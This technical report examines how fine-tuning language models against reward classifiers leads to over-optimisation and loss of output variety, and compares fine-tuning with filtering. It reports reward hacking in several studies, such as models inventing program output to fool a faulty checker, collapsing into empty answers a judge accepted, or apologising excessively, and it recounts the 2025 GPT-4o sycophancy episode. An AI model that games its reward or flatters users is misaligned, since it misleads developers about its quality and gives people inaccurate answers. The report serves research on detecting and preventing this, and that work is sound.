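Larger reward models were harder to exploit, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels improved the gold score substantially, while making four passes over the same labels had no effect on it. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started better. It didn't exploit the reward model more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

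Random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing texts with higher scores then raises quality by half as much as it raises the score, so quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to optimisation producing text outside the range that the reward model had learned to score. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra length stops improving the answers.

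Their reward models gave graded scores, which a language model can raise indefinitely. A yes-or-no reward can't exceed 1, so these curves don't transfer directly to a thresholded classifier. But a language model can still exploit a yes-or-no reward. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which a language model acted as a yes-or-no judge of mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, and this behaviour was established within about 170 steps.

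### Newer results on training

In the "python" experiment mentioned at the start of the report, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) planted errors in a yes-or-no checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The model began writing what looked like a program, followed by an invented result, rather than just adding the word "python" to its usual answers. When the trigger was "Certainly" instead, the model opened its answers with the word and still did the arithmetic. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker, because these answers earned full reward whether or not the sum was right.

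The harm therefore depends on whether the model finds a way to trigger the checker's errors, and on what else the model changes when it learns to do so. Gupta and Joshi report that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to the harm, since training could collapse even when false accepts were very rare at first. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that tolerated errors on only one side of the right answer, but only plateaued with a checker that tolerated them on both sides, even though the second checker made more mistakes.

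Triggers also arise by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a 2026 case in which a reward model had learned to overrate apologies. The language model apologised more and more until training collapsed.

How much optimisation a given number of labels can support was an open question after 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough answer for reward models trained on comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

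√ min(ln M, K)

A budget much larger than ln M therefore brings no benefit and encourages exploitation of the classifier. Adding labels has sharply diminishing returns. If every label is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only about 37%.

The formula fitted the best achievable scores well in tests that used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. A formula with ln M instead of √(ln M) fitted almost as well, so I wouldn't rely on the exact shape. The tests also covered only best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training. Actual policy-gradient training follows a less predictable path and could do worse.

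### Choosing among samples

Best-of-n can over-optimise a score without changing any weights, because with a large n it tends to select texts that the score overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Under best-of-n, true quality provably changes direction at most once as n increases. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline throughout, or decline and then improve. An imperfect score doesn't necessarily cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every text, which doesn't change the ranking and so doesn't change which text is chosen.

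The proof assumes that no two texts have the same score, so it covers a classifier's raw score but not its yes-or-no label. With only the label, extra samples stop helping once it is almost certain that at least one will pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a filter with a small sampling budget performs almost as if it made no false accepts, but that its performance stops improving when the budget is large. With the classifier in the example above and a difficult prompt for which only 1% of outputs are good, about 8% of accepted outputs would be good, however many samples the program drew.

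### When the labels reward the wrong thing

In the examples so far, the classifier's answers differed from its labellers' answers. Even when they match, fine-tuning with the classifier can teach the model something its developers didn't want.

OpenAI's 2019 summariser over-optimised its reward model by copying sentences from the source. OpenAI told its labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. For news articles, only 2.5% of the sentences in the fine-tuned model's summaries were not in the source, compared with 96.7% in the human-written reference summaries. For Reddit posts, the figures were 29.0% and 98.9%.

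Copying made the summaries truthful, which was part of the training's purpose. The researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model and judged 29 of the fine-tuned model's to be accurate, but only 6 of those from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. But labellers strongly preferred copied text to the reference summaries, even when it was just the first three sentences of the article. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Testing the model with the same labellers would have made it look successful, because they would have used the same shortcut.

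A much larger failure of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

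The update did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company launched the update based on the users' response. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

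The user trial had the same flaw as the reward, since both measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. The expert testers had used a different standard, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it should have paid more attention to the testers.

### Fresh labels

Labelling the model's current output is the most direct remedy, because the classifier can then be trained on the texts it now gets wrong. OpenAI needed to do this for its 2019 summariser, which performed poorly when people labelled only samples from the original GPT-2. But collecting labels during training was awkward, because they had to come back within about 30 minutes and the researchers often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had finished. They recommended alternating between large batches of labelling and training.

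Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the final score by β × d × ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the formula holds for short distances, where Gao and colleagues expect it to fail.

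Developers can also use new labels to correct the updates directly. Moya and colleagues audited accepted answers in their digit task and trained the model away from the wrong ones, after removing the part of each correction that would have changed the pass rate. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's test answers were correct. When they audited a quarter, 95.2% were correct, compared with 2.2% for the uncorrected model. But the audits were always right, and there was essentially one way to cheat, so a few examples were enough to expose it. Auditing a quarter would also be a lot of work for people, who would have to make 225 judgements per update for a batch of 1,000 texts with a 90% pass rate.

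Retraining a classifier on bad text it accepted may not stop it from accepting other bad text. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judges on the meaningless strings that the judges had wrongly accepted, which prevented all eight collapses previously seen across two datasets. A new search then found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several classifiers and reward only text that all of them accept. This helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each have the error rates from the first example, and their mistakes are independent. Together they pass 81% of good text and 1% of bad text, so about 0.5% of the text that passes both is bad, compared with 4.5% for one classifier.

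Real classifiers tend to share mistakes, particularly when they learn from the same labels or start from the same language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce over-optimisation without eliminating it. Gupta and Joshi report that a panel of nine leading language models acting as judges was equivalent to about two independent votes. An ensemble also can't correct a preference that all the labellers share, such as a taste for copied summaries.

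### KL limits and early stopping

A KL penalty slows the model's drift away from text that the classifier can judge, which makes the most extreme exploitation harder to reach, but it doesn't steer the model towards good text. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

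Early stopping requires an outside judgement of quality, because the reward doesn't show when to stop. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record, including every sample, label and gradient, would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Khalaf and colleagues use a set of texts with known true quality to find the best n for best-of-n, and this search is simple because true quality changes direction only once as n increases. Quality may change direction more than once during policy-gradient training, so developers should save versions of the model throughout and have people compare several of them.

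A short pilot run can give some warning of over-optimisation. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models against seven kinds of faulty checker on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. They could predict the type of failure by auditing the checker and measuring how often the reward reached its maximum in a short pilot run.

### A held-out human test

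The most informative check is to have people label the final model's output, without using those labels to train the model or to decide when to stop training. A second language model is a weaker substitute for human labellers. Gupta and Joshi describe work in which models trained against reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality.

The test is most useful if people also label some of the base model's output, both accepted and rejected. Developers can then calculate how much bad text ideal training would leave at the new pass rate, as in the GPT-2 comparison, and check whether the real model produces more. In the first example, 4.5% of accepted text and 79% of rejected text was bad. At a pass rate of 95%, ideal training would leave about 8% bad text, so if people found 20% in the test, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

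If 4.5% of accepted outputs are bad, a sample of about 300 is enough to measure that share to within roughly 2.4 percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a large shift towards false accepts but would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. At least some of the testers should also work from different instructions than the original labellers, with time to read carefully and permission to object to problems nobody thought to ask about.

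## Loss of diversity

A fine-tuned model can produce the same story every time and still pass a human test on every output, because testers, like the classifier, usually judge one text at a time. Researchers call this failure mode collapse. Unlike over-optimisation, which depends on the classifier's mistakes, it can happen even when the classifier makes none.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 acceptable continuations. A model that always writes the same one of them has a pass rate of 100% and earns the maximum reward. So does a model that writes all 1,000 equally often, or in any other proportions. Dymetman points out that plain REINFORCE therefore has infinitely many best solutions.

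Among models whose text always passes the classifier, a KL penalty favours the filtered distribution, but only weakly when β is small. Suppose the base model's pass rate is 60% and one acceptable sentence has a probability of 0.06%. A model that always writes that sentence has a divergence of 7.4 nats from the base model, compared with 0.5 for the filtered distribution. At β = 0.01, this difference lowers the repetitive model's score by only 0.07. The repetitive model would therefore score higher than any varied model with a pass rate below about 93%.

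### Larger updates for likelier texts

Gradient training also tends to favour accepted texts that were already common. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, trace this loss of diversity to two biases. They analyse a simplified form of training in which the correct answers in a sample from the base model earn 1 and everything else earns 0. The selection bias is that correct answers with a higher probability under the base model are more likely to be in the sample. The reinforcement bias is that a correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had.

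The reinforcement bias is less harmful than it sounds because it leaves the ratio between correct answers unchanged. If one correct answer rises from 20% to 30% and another from 10% to 15%, the first gains twice as much but remains twice as likely as the second. Filtering also preserves this ratio. In this analysis, the narrowing must come from the correct answers that the sample misses, because they receive no reward and lose probability to the rest. In a group of eight samples, a text with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance of appearing at least once, while a text with a probability of 0.1% has a 0.8% chance. Missed answers probably also explain why Zhu and colleagues' right-only training lost coverage.

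Policy-gradient training can narrow the output even without sampling noise, because the pushes on the logits are proportional to probability. In the four-sentence example, waving starts out twice as likely as leaving. If training continues in small, exact steps, waving is about 4 times as likely by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and about 16 times as likely at 99%. (In a real model, shared weights could make the drift faster or slower.)

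Gai and colleagues' remedy, differential smoothing, gives larger rewards to correct answers, and larger penalties to wrong ones, the less likely the model was to write them. In one comparison with the base model, ordinary GRPO raised the share of problems solved in one attempt by 9.5 percentage points but lowered the share solved at least once in 8,192 attempts by 3.8 points. Differential smoothing raised both shares, by 12.7 and 1.6 points respectively.

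### When the model can't represent the filtered distribution

The second mechanism comes from the limits of the model in training. To reproduce the filtered distribution word by word, it would have to multiply the base model's probability for each next word by

V(text with that word) / V(text so far)

where V is the chance that the base model's continuation will end up accepted. After every possible opening, in other words, the model needs to know how much each word would change the odds of acceptance. Learning to write a single acceptable sentence is much easier.

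Dymetman gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. Every text is three tokens long, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible texts. The classifier accepts the nine in which the first and last tokens match, and the base model writes one of these about 35% of the time. The model being trained chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't link the last token to the first.

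Dymetman trained this model with KL penalties of various strengths. The entropy in the table below is for whole sequences, and its exponential is roughly the number of equally likely sequences that would have the same entropy.

| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
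| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The base model has an entropy of about 3.1, equivalent to 22 equally likely sequences. The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0, equivalent to seven. At 1/β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on three sequences, which it can write by copying the previous token. At 1/β = 10, it puts 97% on a single sequence. The pattern was similar for eight randomly generated base models.

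The model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, which explains why the number of distinct sequences falls to three, but not why it falls further to one. A perfect pass rate allows just one first token for each middle token, and so at most three sequences. But a model that varies the first token and then repeats it would also pass every time, and it would be closer to the base model than one that writes only 000. It would therefore score higher at every β, so the training procedure must have failed to find it.

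Dymetman found a similar problem in a model that could represent the filtered distribution perfectly. Steep early gains in pass rate led the model towards a single sequence before it could get near the filtered distribution. Starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering β in stages instead of starting with a small value.

Dymetman also used the KL divergence in the opposite direction to calculate the version of the restricted model that best covers the filtered distribution. This version keeps the variety, but in this example its pass rate is only 39%, barely above the base model's 35%, so it would be no use to a developer who needs nearly all of the output to pass.

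### Measuring variety

In a model with 27 possible outputs, entropy is easy to calculate. For real text, researchers use rougher measures.

One measure of diversity is the share of distinct n-grams, or runs of n words, in a set of outputs. It is simple to compute, but it gives gibberish a high score and counts "She thanked him and left" and "He said thanks, then went home" as completely different despite their similar meanings.

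A second measure is semantic spread. An embedding model converts each output into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and the spread is the average distance between the lists for each pair of outputs. This handles paraphrases better, but it depends on which differences the embedding model represents. Irrelevant and wrong answers also increase the spread.

For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

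pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

Pass@k is a poor measure of variety when success is easy. If a story model passes 77% of the time on every prompt, at least one of four attempts will pass 99.7% of the time, whether the four stories are different or nearly identical.

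### Where language models lose their variety

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured all of these on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows the average share of the base model's semantic spread that remained in two lines of models.

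| After training on | Models that reason first | Models that answer directly |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 38% | 62% |
| Preference pairs | 34% | 39% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 38% | 34% |

Most of the loss in diversity came before reward training. The reasoning models learned from example answers written by only two other language models, which probably explains the steep early drop. A third line of models went straight from the base model to reward training and kept 93% of the diversity.

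The rewards did not directly target most of the 15 tasks, so this doesn't show that yes-or-no rewards are harmless. On school mathematics problems, which were close to what the rewards covered, the reward stage removed 37% of the base model's spread in the direct-answer line. Among the models that had only reward training, those rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88% of the spread on average, compared with 99% for the one rewarded for following instructions.

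Stories changed the most clearly. In the reasoning line, semantic spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the final model wrote similar stories in more varied words. Sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about 6.9 different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final model. A language-model judge still preferred the final model's stories more than 97% of the time. Models trained only with rewards kept nearly all their variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. None of their rewards covered creative writing, so the comparison doesn't show what a story classifier would do.

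Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so the model's correct answers had also become less varied. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% in two sets of coding problems. They also cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models produced more varied high-quality outputs than other models.

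The same three researchers found little or no loss in some conditions in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026). They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. When the model had first learned only from Reddit examples, preference training reduced its semantic spread from 0.46 to 0.21 with PPO, 0.24 with DPO and 0.35 with GRPO, but only to 0.41 with KTO, which learns from yes-or-no labels instead of pairs. When the model had first learned from examples of news summaries, the spread was 0.30 before preference training and 0.30 or 0.31 after every method. But those examples had already lowered the spread from 0.46 to 0.30, so preference training may have had little diversity left to remove.

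### Training towards the filtered distribution

Another approach is to make the filtered distribution the explicit target, and to penalise the model for neglecting parts of it. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, do this by giving an accepted text y the reward

(p\*(y) / π(y))^(1 − α) − 1

where p\*(y) is its probability under the filtered distribution and π(y) its probability under the model in training. A rejected text gets −1. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much the reward depends on variety.

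Suppose the filtered distribution gives waving a probability of 0.67 and leaving 0.33, but the model has drifted to 0.90 and 0.05, with 0.05 left for a stabbing. The rewards would be:

| Text | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He waved | −0.26 | −0.14 | −0.0003 |
| He left | +5.67 | +1.58 | +0.002 |
| He stabbed the guard | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0, the model loses reward for an acceptable sentence that it produces too often and gains a lot for one that it produces too rarely. When α is close to 1, the reward is nearly equal to the yes-or-no label minus 1, so the rare sentence earns almost no extra reward.

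Kruszewski and colleagues tested this on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others, with 256 attempts at each. They also measured the entropy of the premises, which are the earlier results that the model used in its proofs.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Premise entropy |
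|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| New method, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| New method, α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| New method, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

GRPO without a KL penalty made the model more reliable but left it unable to solve 11 problems that the base model could. For one problem, it wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The new method at α = 0.25 avoided this loss. GRPO with a strong KL penalty also avoided it and came within three problems of the new method. A developer who already uses a KL penalty should probably try raising its weight, β, before switching to the new method.

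The result at α = 0.96 appears to combine nearly all of GRPO's reliability with nearly all of the base model's coverage. Some of that may be luck, since coverage at α = 0.97 was only 81.5%. The experiment also used only one task and one base model.

The lower success rate in a single attempt is the main drawback for a safety classifier. Many failed attempts are acceptable in theorem proving because Lean discards them, but readers see the failures of a story generator that has no filter. Kruszewski and colleagues themselves warn that weaker adherence to the constraint could be more worrying when developers use such methods to align a model's behaviour.

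### Adding variety to the reward

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DARLING. It generates eight responses to each prompt, and a second classifier groups those that mean the same thing. DARLING then multiplies each response's quality reward by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are distinct, the first two keep two thirds of their reward and the others keep all of it.

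Multiplying the reward by an originality score suits a yes-or-no classifier, because rejected text gets a reward of zero however original it is. Adding the score as a bonus would also reward originality in unacceptable text.

On general chat prompts, where the quality reward was a graded score, GRPO without the variety term cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DARLING raised the number to 5.49 and also did better than GRPO on tests of quality. The share of distinct four-word sequences barely reflected the loss of diversity under GRPO, falling only from 93.9% to 92.8%. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, a larger Llama model answered "Amazon" every time. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

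The count of distinct answers favors DARLING, because the classifier used for the count and the one that supplied the reward were trained on the same human labels. Mathematics provides a more independent check, with a yes-or-no quality reward. Averaged over four competitions, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 percentage points in one attempt and 7.6 points within 128 attempts for a 4-billion-parameter model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. GRPO didn't reduce the smaller model's coverage, though, as the share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 50.2% before training to 53.4% after.

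A model can exploit a variety reward like any other reward. When Li and colleagues measured variety in mathematics by distinct four-word sequences, the model often switched languages or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. With a yes-or-no reward, the target is then equal probability for every accepted outcome. That may suit a short list of valid answers, but it's a poor target for sentences, because an awkward acceptable sentence would become as common as a natural one. The filtered distribution keeps natural sentences more likely, as they are in the base model. *PRISM* (2026) lists several other recent approaches, including bonuses for exploring outputs the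 model has rarely tried, so researchers have not settled on one.

### Asking for variety

Sometimes a different prompt is enough to recover diversity. In an experiment in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), models had to list as many answers to a simple question as they could in one response. A single answer covered about 6% of the possible ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 67% with 20 answers and 92% with 100, and GPT-4o did about as well. Both models had undergone the kind of training that tends to narrow the output, but it had evidently not erased the other answers.

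*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related technique, verbalized sampling. The user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and a program picks one at random using those probabilities. In the experiment with simple questions, this did no better overall than just asking for a list. The guide also suggests that one reason models' output becomes less varied is that human raters tend to prefer familiar text. That preference probably affects answers to a narrow question, such as whether anyone gets hurt, less than answers to a question about which story is better.

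Prompting requires a model that follows instructions, which GPT-2 did not reliably do, and varying a set of whole stories this way is much harder than varying a list of short answers. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a more demanding method for stories. Its models learn from annotated text during their original training, and later generate an annotation before writing each story. This gave more varied stories of similar quality. Adding the annotations only in later training hardly helped, so a developer who starts from someone else's base model can't easily use the method.

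### When less variety is better

Reducing the variety of a model's outputs is not always harmful. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends on the task, and that a single answer can need both consistency and variety. For example, a reply to someone with severe chronic pain should always warn against dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments.

Gai and colleagues measured how this depends on the number of correct solutions. They added a general bonus for variety to GRPO and looked at how it changed success within eight attempts:

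| Task | Average number of distinct correct solutions | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine the given numbers to reach a target. A story prompt has far more acceptable continuations than any of these puzzles has solutions, so variety should matter more in story writing.

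Even for factual questions, narrowing a model's range of answers helps only if the remaining answers are right. Karouzos and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

Fine-tuning with a reward classifier is meant to remove the variety among rejected texts. In Dymetman's example, a perfect filter would lower entropy from 3.1 to 2.0, so only the further fall to 0.04 is mode collapse. Developers can make the same comparison for a real model by filtering the base model's output with the classifier, taking the same number of accepted texts per prompt from the fine-tuned model, and comparing the semantic spread of the two sets at the same temperature. Reading a dozen continuations of one prompt side by side also helps,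 since a person will quickly notice if they all tell the same story.

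## Filtering, fine-tuning, or both

A filter keeps the variety in the base model's acceptable text, while fine-tuning tends to narrow it. The two also differ in other ways that matter to a developer:

| | Filtering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per output | 1/A draws on average for a prompt with pass rate A, and a classifier run for each | One draw |
| Setting up | A classifier and a threshold | A classifier, a training run and several settings to tune |
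| False accepts | Become 1/A times as common | Can come to dominate the output |
| Variety of accepted text | As in the base model | Usually narrower |
| Changing the rule later | Move the threshold or replace the classifier | Train again, preferably from the base model |

The last row matters more than it may seem because rules change. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in 2026 by retraining a classifier. A company that had trained its chatbot to avoid the subject would have had to retrain the chatbot to make the same change.

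Sometimes only one of the two methods will work. A developer who can't change a model's weights can still filter its output. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can leave the filter out, so only fine-tuning will have any effect.

### When training pays for itself

Let g be the cost of generating one text, c the cost of running the classifier on it, and T the one-off cost of training. With a filter, each output costs (g + c)/A on average. A fine-tuned model without a filter costs g, so training pays for itself after

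T / [(g + c)/A − g]

outputs. Both methods need the labels and the classifier, so their cost drops out.

Suppose training uses two million samples, as OpenAI's GPT-2 experiments did in 2019, and each takes five times as much compute as generating an ordinary text because of the weight updates. Training then takes as much compute as generating ten million texts. Suppose also that running the classifier adds 10% to the compute for each text generated. The last column is for a fine-tuned model whose texts pass the filter 99.9% of the time and are still filtered.

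| Base model's pass rate | Draws per output | Break-even, fine-tuned model alone | Break-even, fine-tuned model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 45 million outputs | 83 million |
| 75% | 1.3 | 21 million | 27 million |
| 50% | 2 | 8.3 million | 9.1 million |
| 10% | 10 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 1% | 100 | 92,000 | 92,000 |

The table assumes that every prompt has the same pass rate. Redwood's filter needed 2 to 2.5 draws per output despite an average pass rate of about 75%, which lowers the break-even point for using the fine-tuned model alone from 21 million outputs to 6 to 8 million. A research project will never produce that many outputs, but a popular chatbot could in a day.

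*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured the processor time of two ways to get better images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One was to fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning to draw what the prompt asks for. The other was to draw 16 images from the base model and have a second model pick one. A single image took 1.75 seconds and the best of 16 took 28.7 seconds, so the fine-tuned model saves 1,000 hours about every 134,000 prompts. Its training took about 2,000 hours, which it would make up after about 268,000 prompts. Compared with a yes-or-no filter, it would need more prompts to make up that time, because the filter stops at the first image it accepts.

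Fine-tuning worked better than filtering, though. People judged the picked image correct for 70.4% of prompts and a single image from the fine-tuned model correct for 75.9%. The whole gap came from prompts that specify a position, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. For these prompts, a person looking through eight base-model images found a correct one only 52% of the time, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct 92% of the time. For the other prompts, about three base-model images were enough.

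A filter can only pass what the base model sometimes produces. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) studies a model that writes programs to draw pictures. Extrapolating from smaller samples, it estimates that the baseline model would need about a million attempts to match the benefit of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Stories without injuries are much easier for the base model to produce, so this limit is a weak reason to fine-tune a story generator.

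### Why Redwood dropped the second step

Redwood had planned to build its filter first and then train a single generator to write equally safe text without one, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. The second step was meant to address the concern that running a generator and a classifier repeatedly for each sentence might take too much computation to compete with an unfiltered model. Redwood also expected progress on this step to be easier to measure, since checking outputs with a classifier takes far fewer resources than having people check them.

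By 2022, Redwood had decided that the second step, making a generator that needed no filter, wasn't very important. Redwood would have had to invent reinforcement learning methods designed for very high reliability, and it had concluded that the main benefit would be less computation. It seemed easier to reduce computation by using ordinary reinforcement learning to reach 99.9% reliability, then filtering out the remaining failures. If the classifier were an extra output layer on the generator, it could reuse the generator's computations and add almost none of its own. The filter would discard one text in a thousand, so each accepted text would take an average of 1/0.999 draws, or about 0.1% extra.

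Redwood never built this system, and it acknowledged that combining the two models might have some drawback of its own. It later added that such questions were subtler than it had thought and that it no longer fully stood by its claims about them.

The figure of 0.1% is right if every prompt fails once in a thousand draws. If instead 0.1% of prompts always fail and the rest always pass, Redwood's limit of 100 draws makes the average 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1 draws per output. That is 10% extra draws instead of 0.1%, and the program still has no passing output for the prompts that always fail.

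When training reaches the same distribution as the filter, the main benefit of fine-tuning is that it saves computation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, correcting a model that has been optimising an imperfect reward. The correction can be made by rejecting some of the model's output, or by building it into the reward and fine-tuning. In small examples that allow exact calculation, fine-tuning reached the intended distribution even where rejection would have needed an impractically large number of draws.

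In practice, fine-tuning often produces a different result from the ideal one. It can make the model much more likely to produce text that the classifier wrongly accepts, and a filter that uses the same classifier will pass that text. For a project that cared about one failure in 100,000, this is a bigger worry than the amount of compute needed.

### One classifier for both jobs

Fine-tuning removes the bad text that the classifier can recognise. The classifier misses most of the bad text that remains, so filtering with it afterwards adds little.

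In the earlier example of over-optimisation, 70% of the base model's text is good, and the classifier accepts 90% of the good text and 10% of the bad. Suppose fine-tuning raises the pass rate to 99% in the ideal way, without changing the proportions of good and bad text within the accepted or the rejected text. The table also includes a second classifier with the same error rates.

| Set-up | Bad text in the output | Draws per output |
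|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1 |
| Base model, first classifier as filter | 4.5% | 1.52 |
| Fine-tuned model | 5.3% | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, first classifier as filter | 4.5% | 1.01 |
| Fine-tuned model, second classifier as filter, independent mistakes | 0.6% | 1.17 |
| Fine-tuned model, second classifier as filter, misses half of what the first misses | 2.7% | 1.14 |
| Base model, both classifiers as filters, independent mistakes | 0.5% | 1.75 |

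With one classifier, fine-tuning and filtering together leave as much bad text as filtering alone, but they save half a draw. The large improvement comes from the second classifier, and a developer can get it without fine-tuning by making more draws.

The 2020 GPT-2 experiment makes it less clear whether a filter would help after fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues found that the classifier rejected 15.79% of the fine-tuned science-fiction model's sentences and people rejected 18.27%. If people objected to every sentence that the classifier rejected, a filter would remove most of the bad text, and the bad sentences left would be 2.48% of the original output, or about 3% of what passed. If people objected to none of those sentences, the filter would discard only good text, and about 22% of what passed would be bad. Either extreme is possible because the published rates don't show how much the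 two sets of rejected sentences overlap.

A figure near 10% is more plausible. By the earlier estimate, about 62% of the sentences that the classifier rejected before fine-tuning were bad. If that was still true afterwards, filtering the fine-tuned model's text would leave about 10% of it bad and take 1.19 draws per output. Filtering the original model's text would leave about 7% bad and take 1.54 draws. On these rough numbers, fine-tuning would have saved about a third of a draw per output without improving the filtered text.

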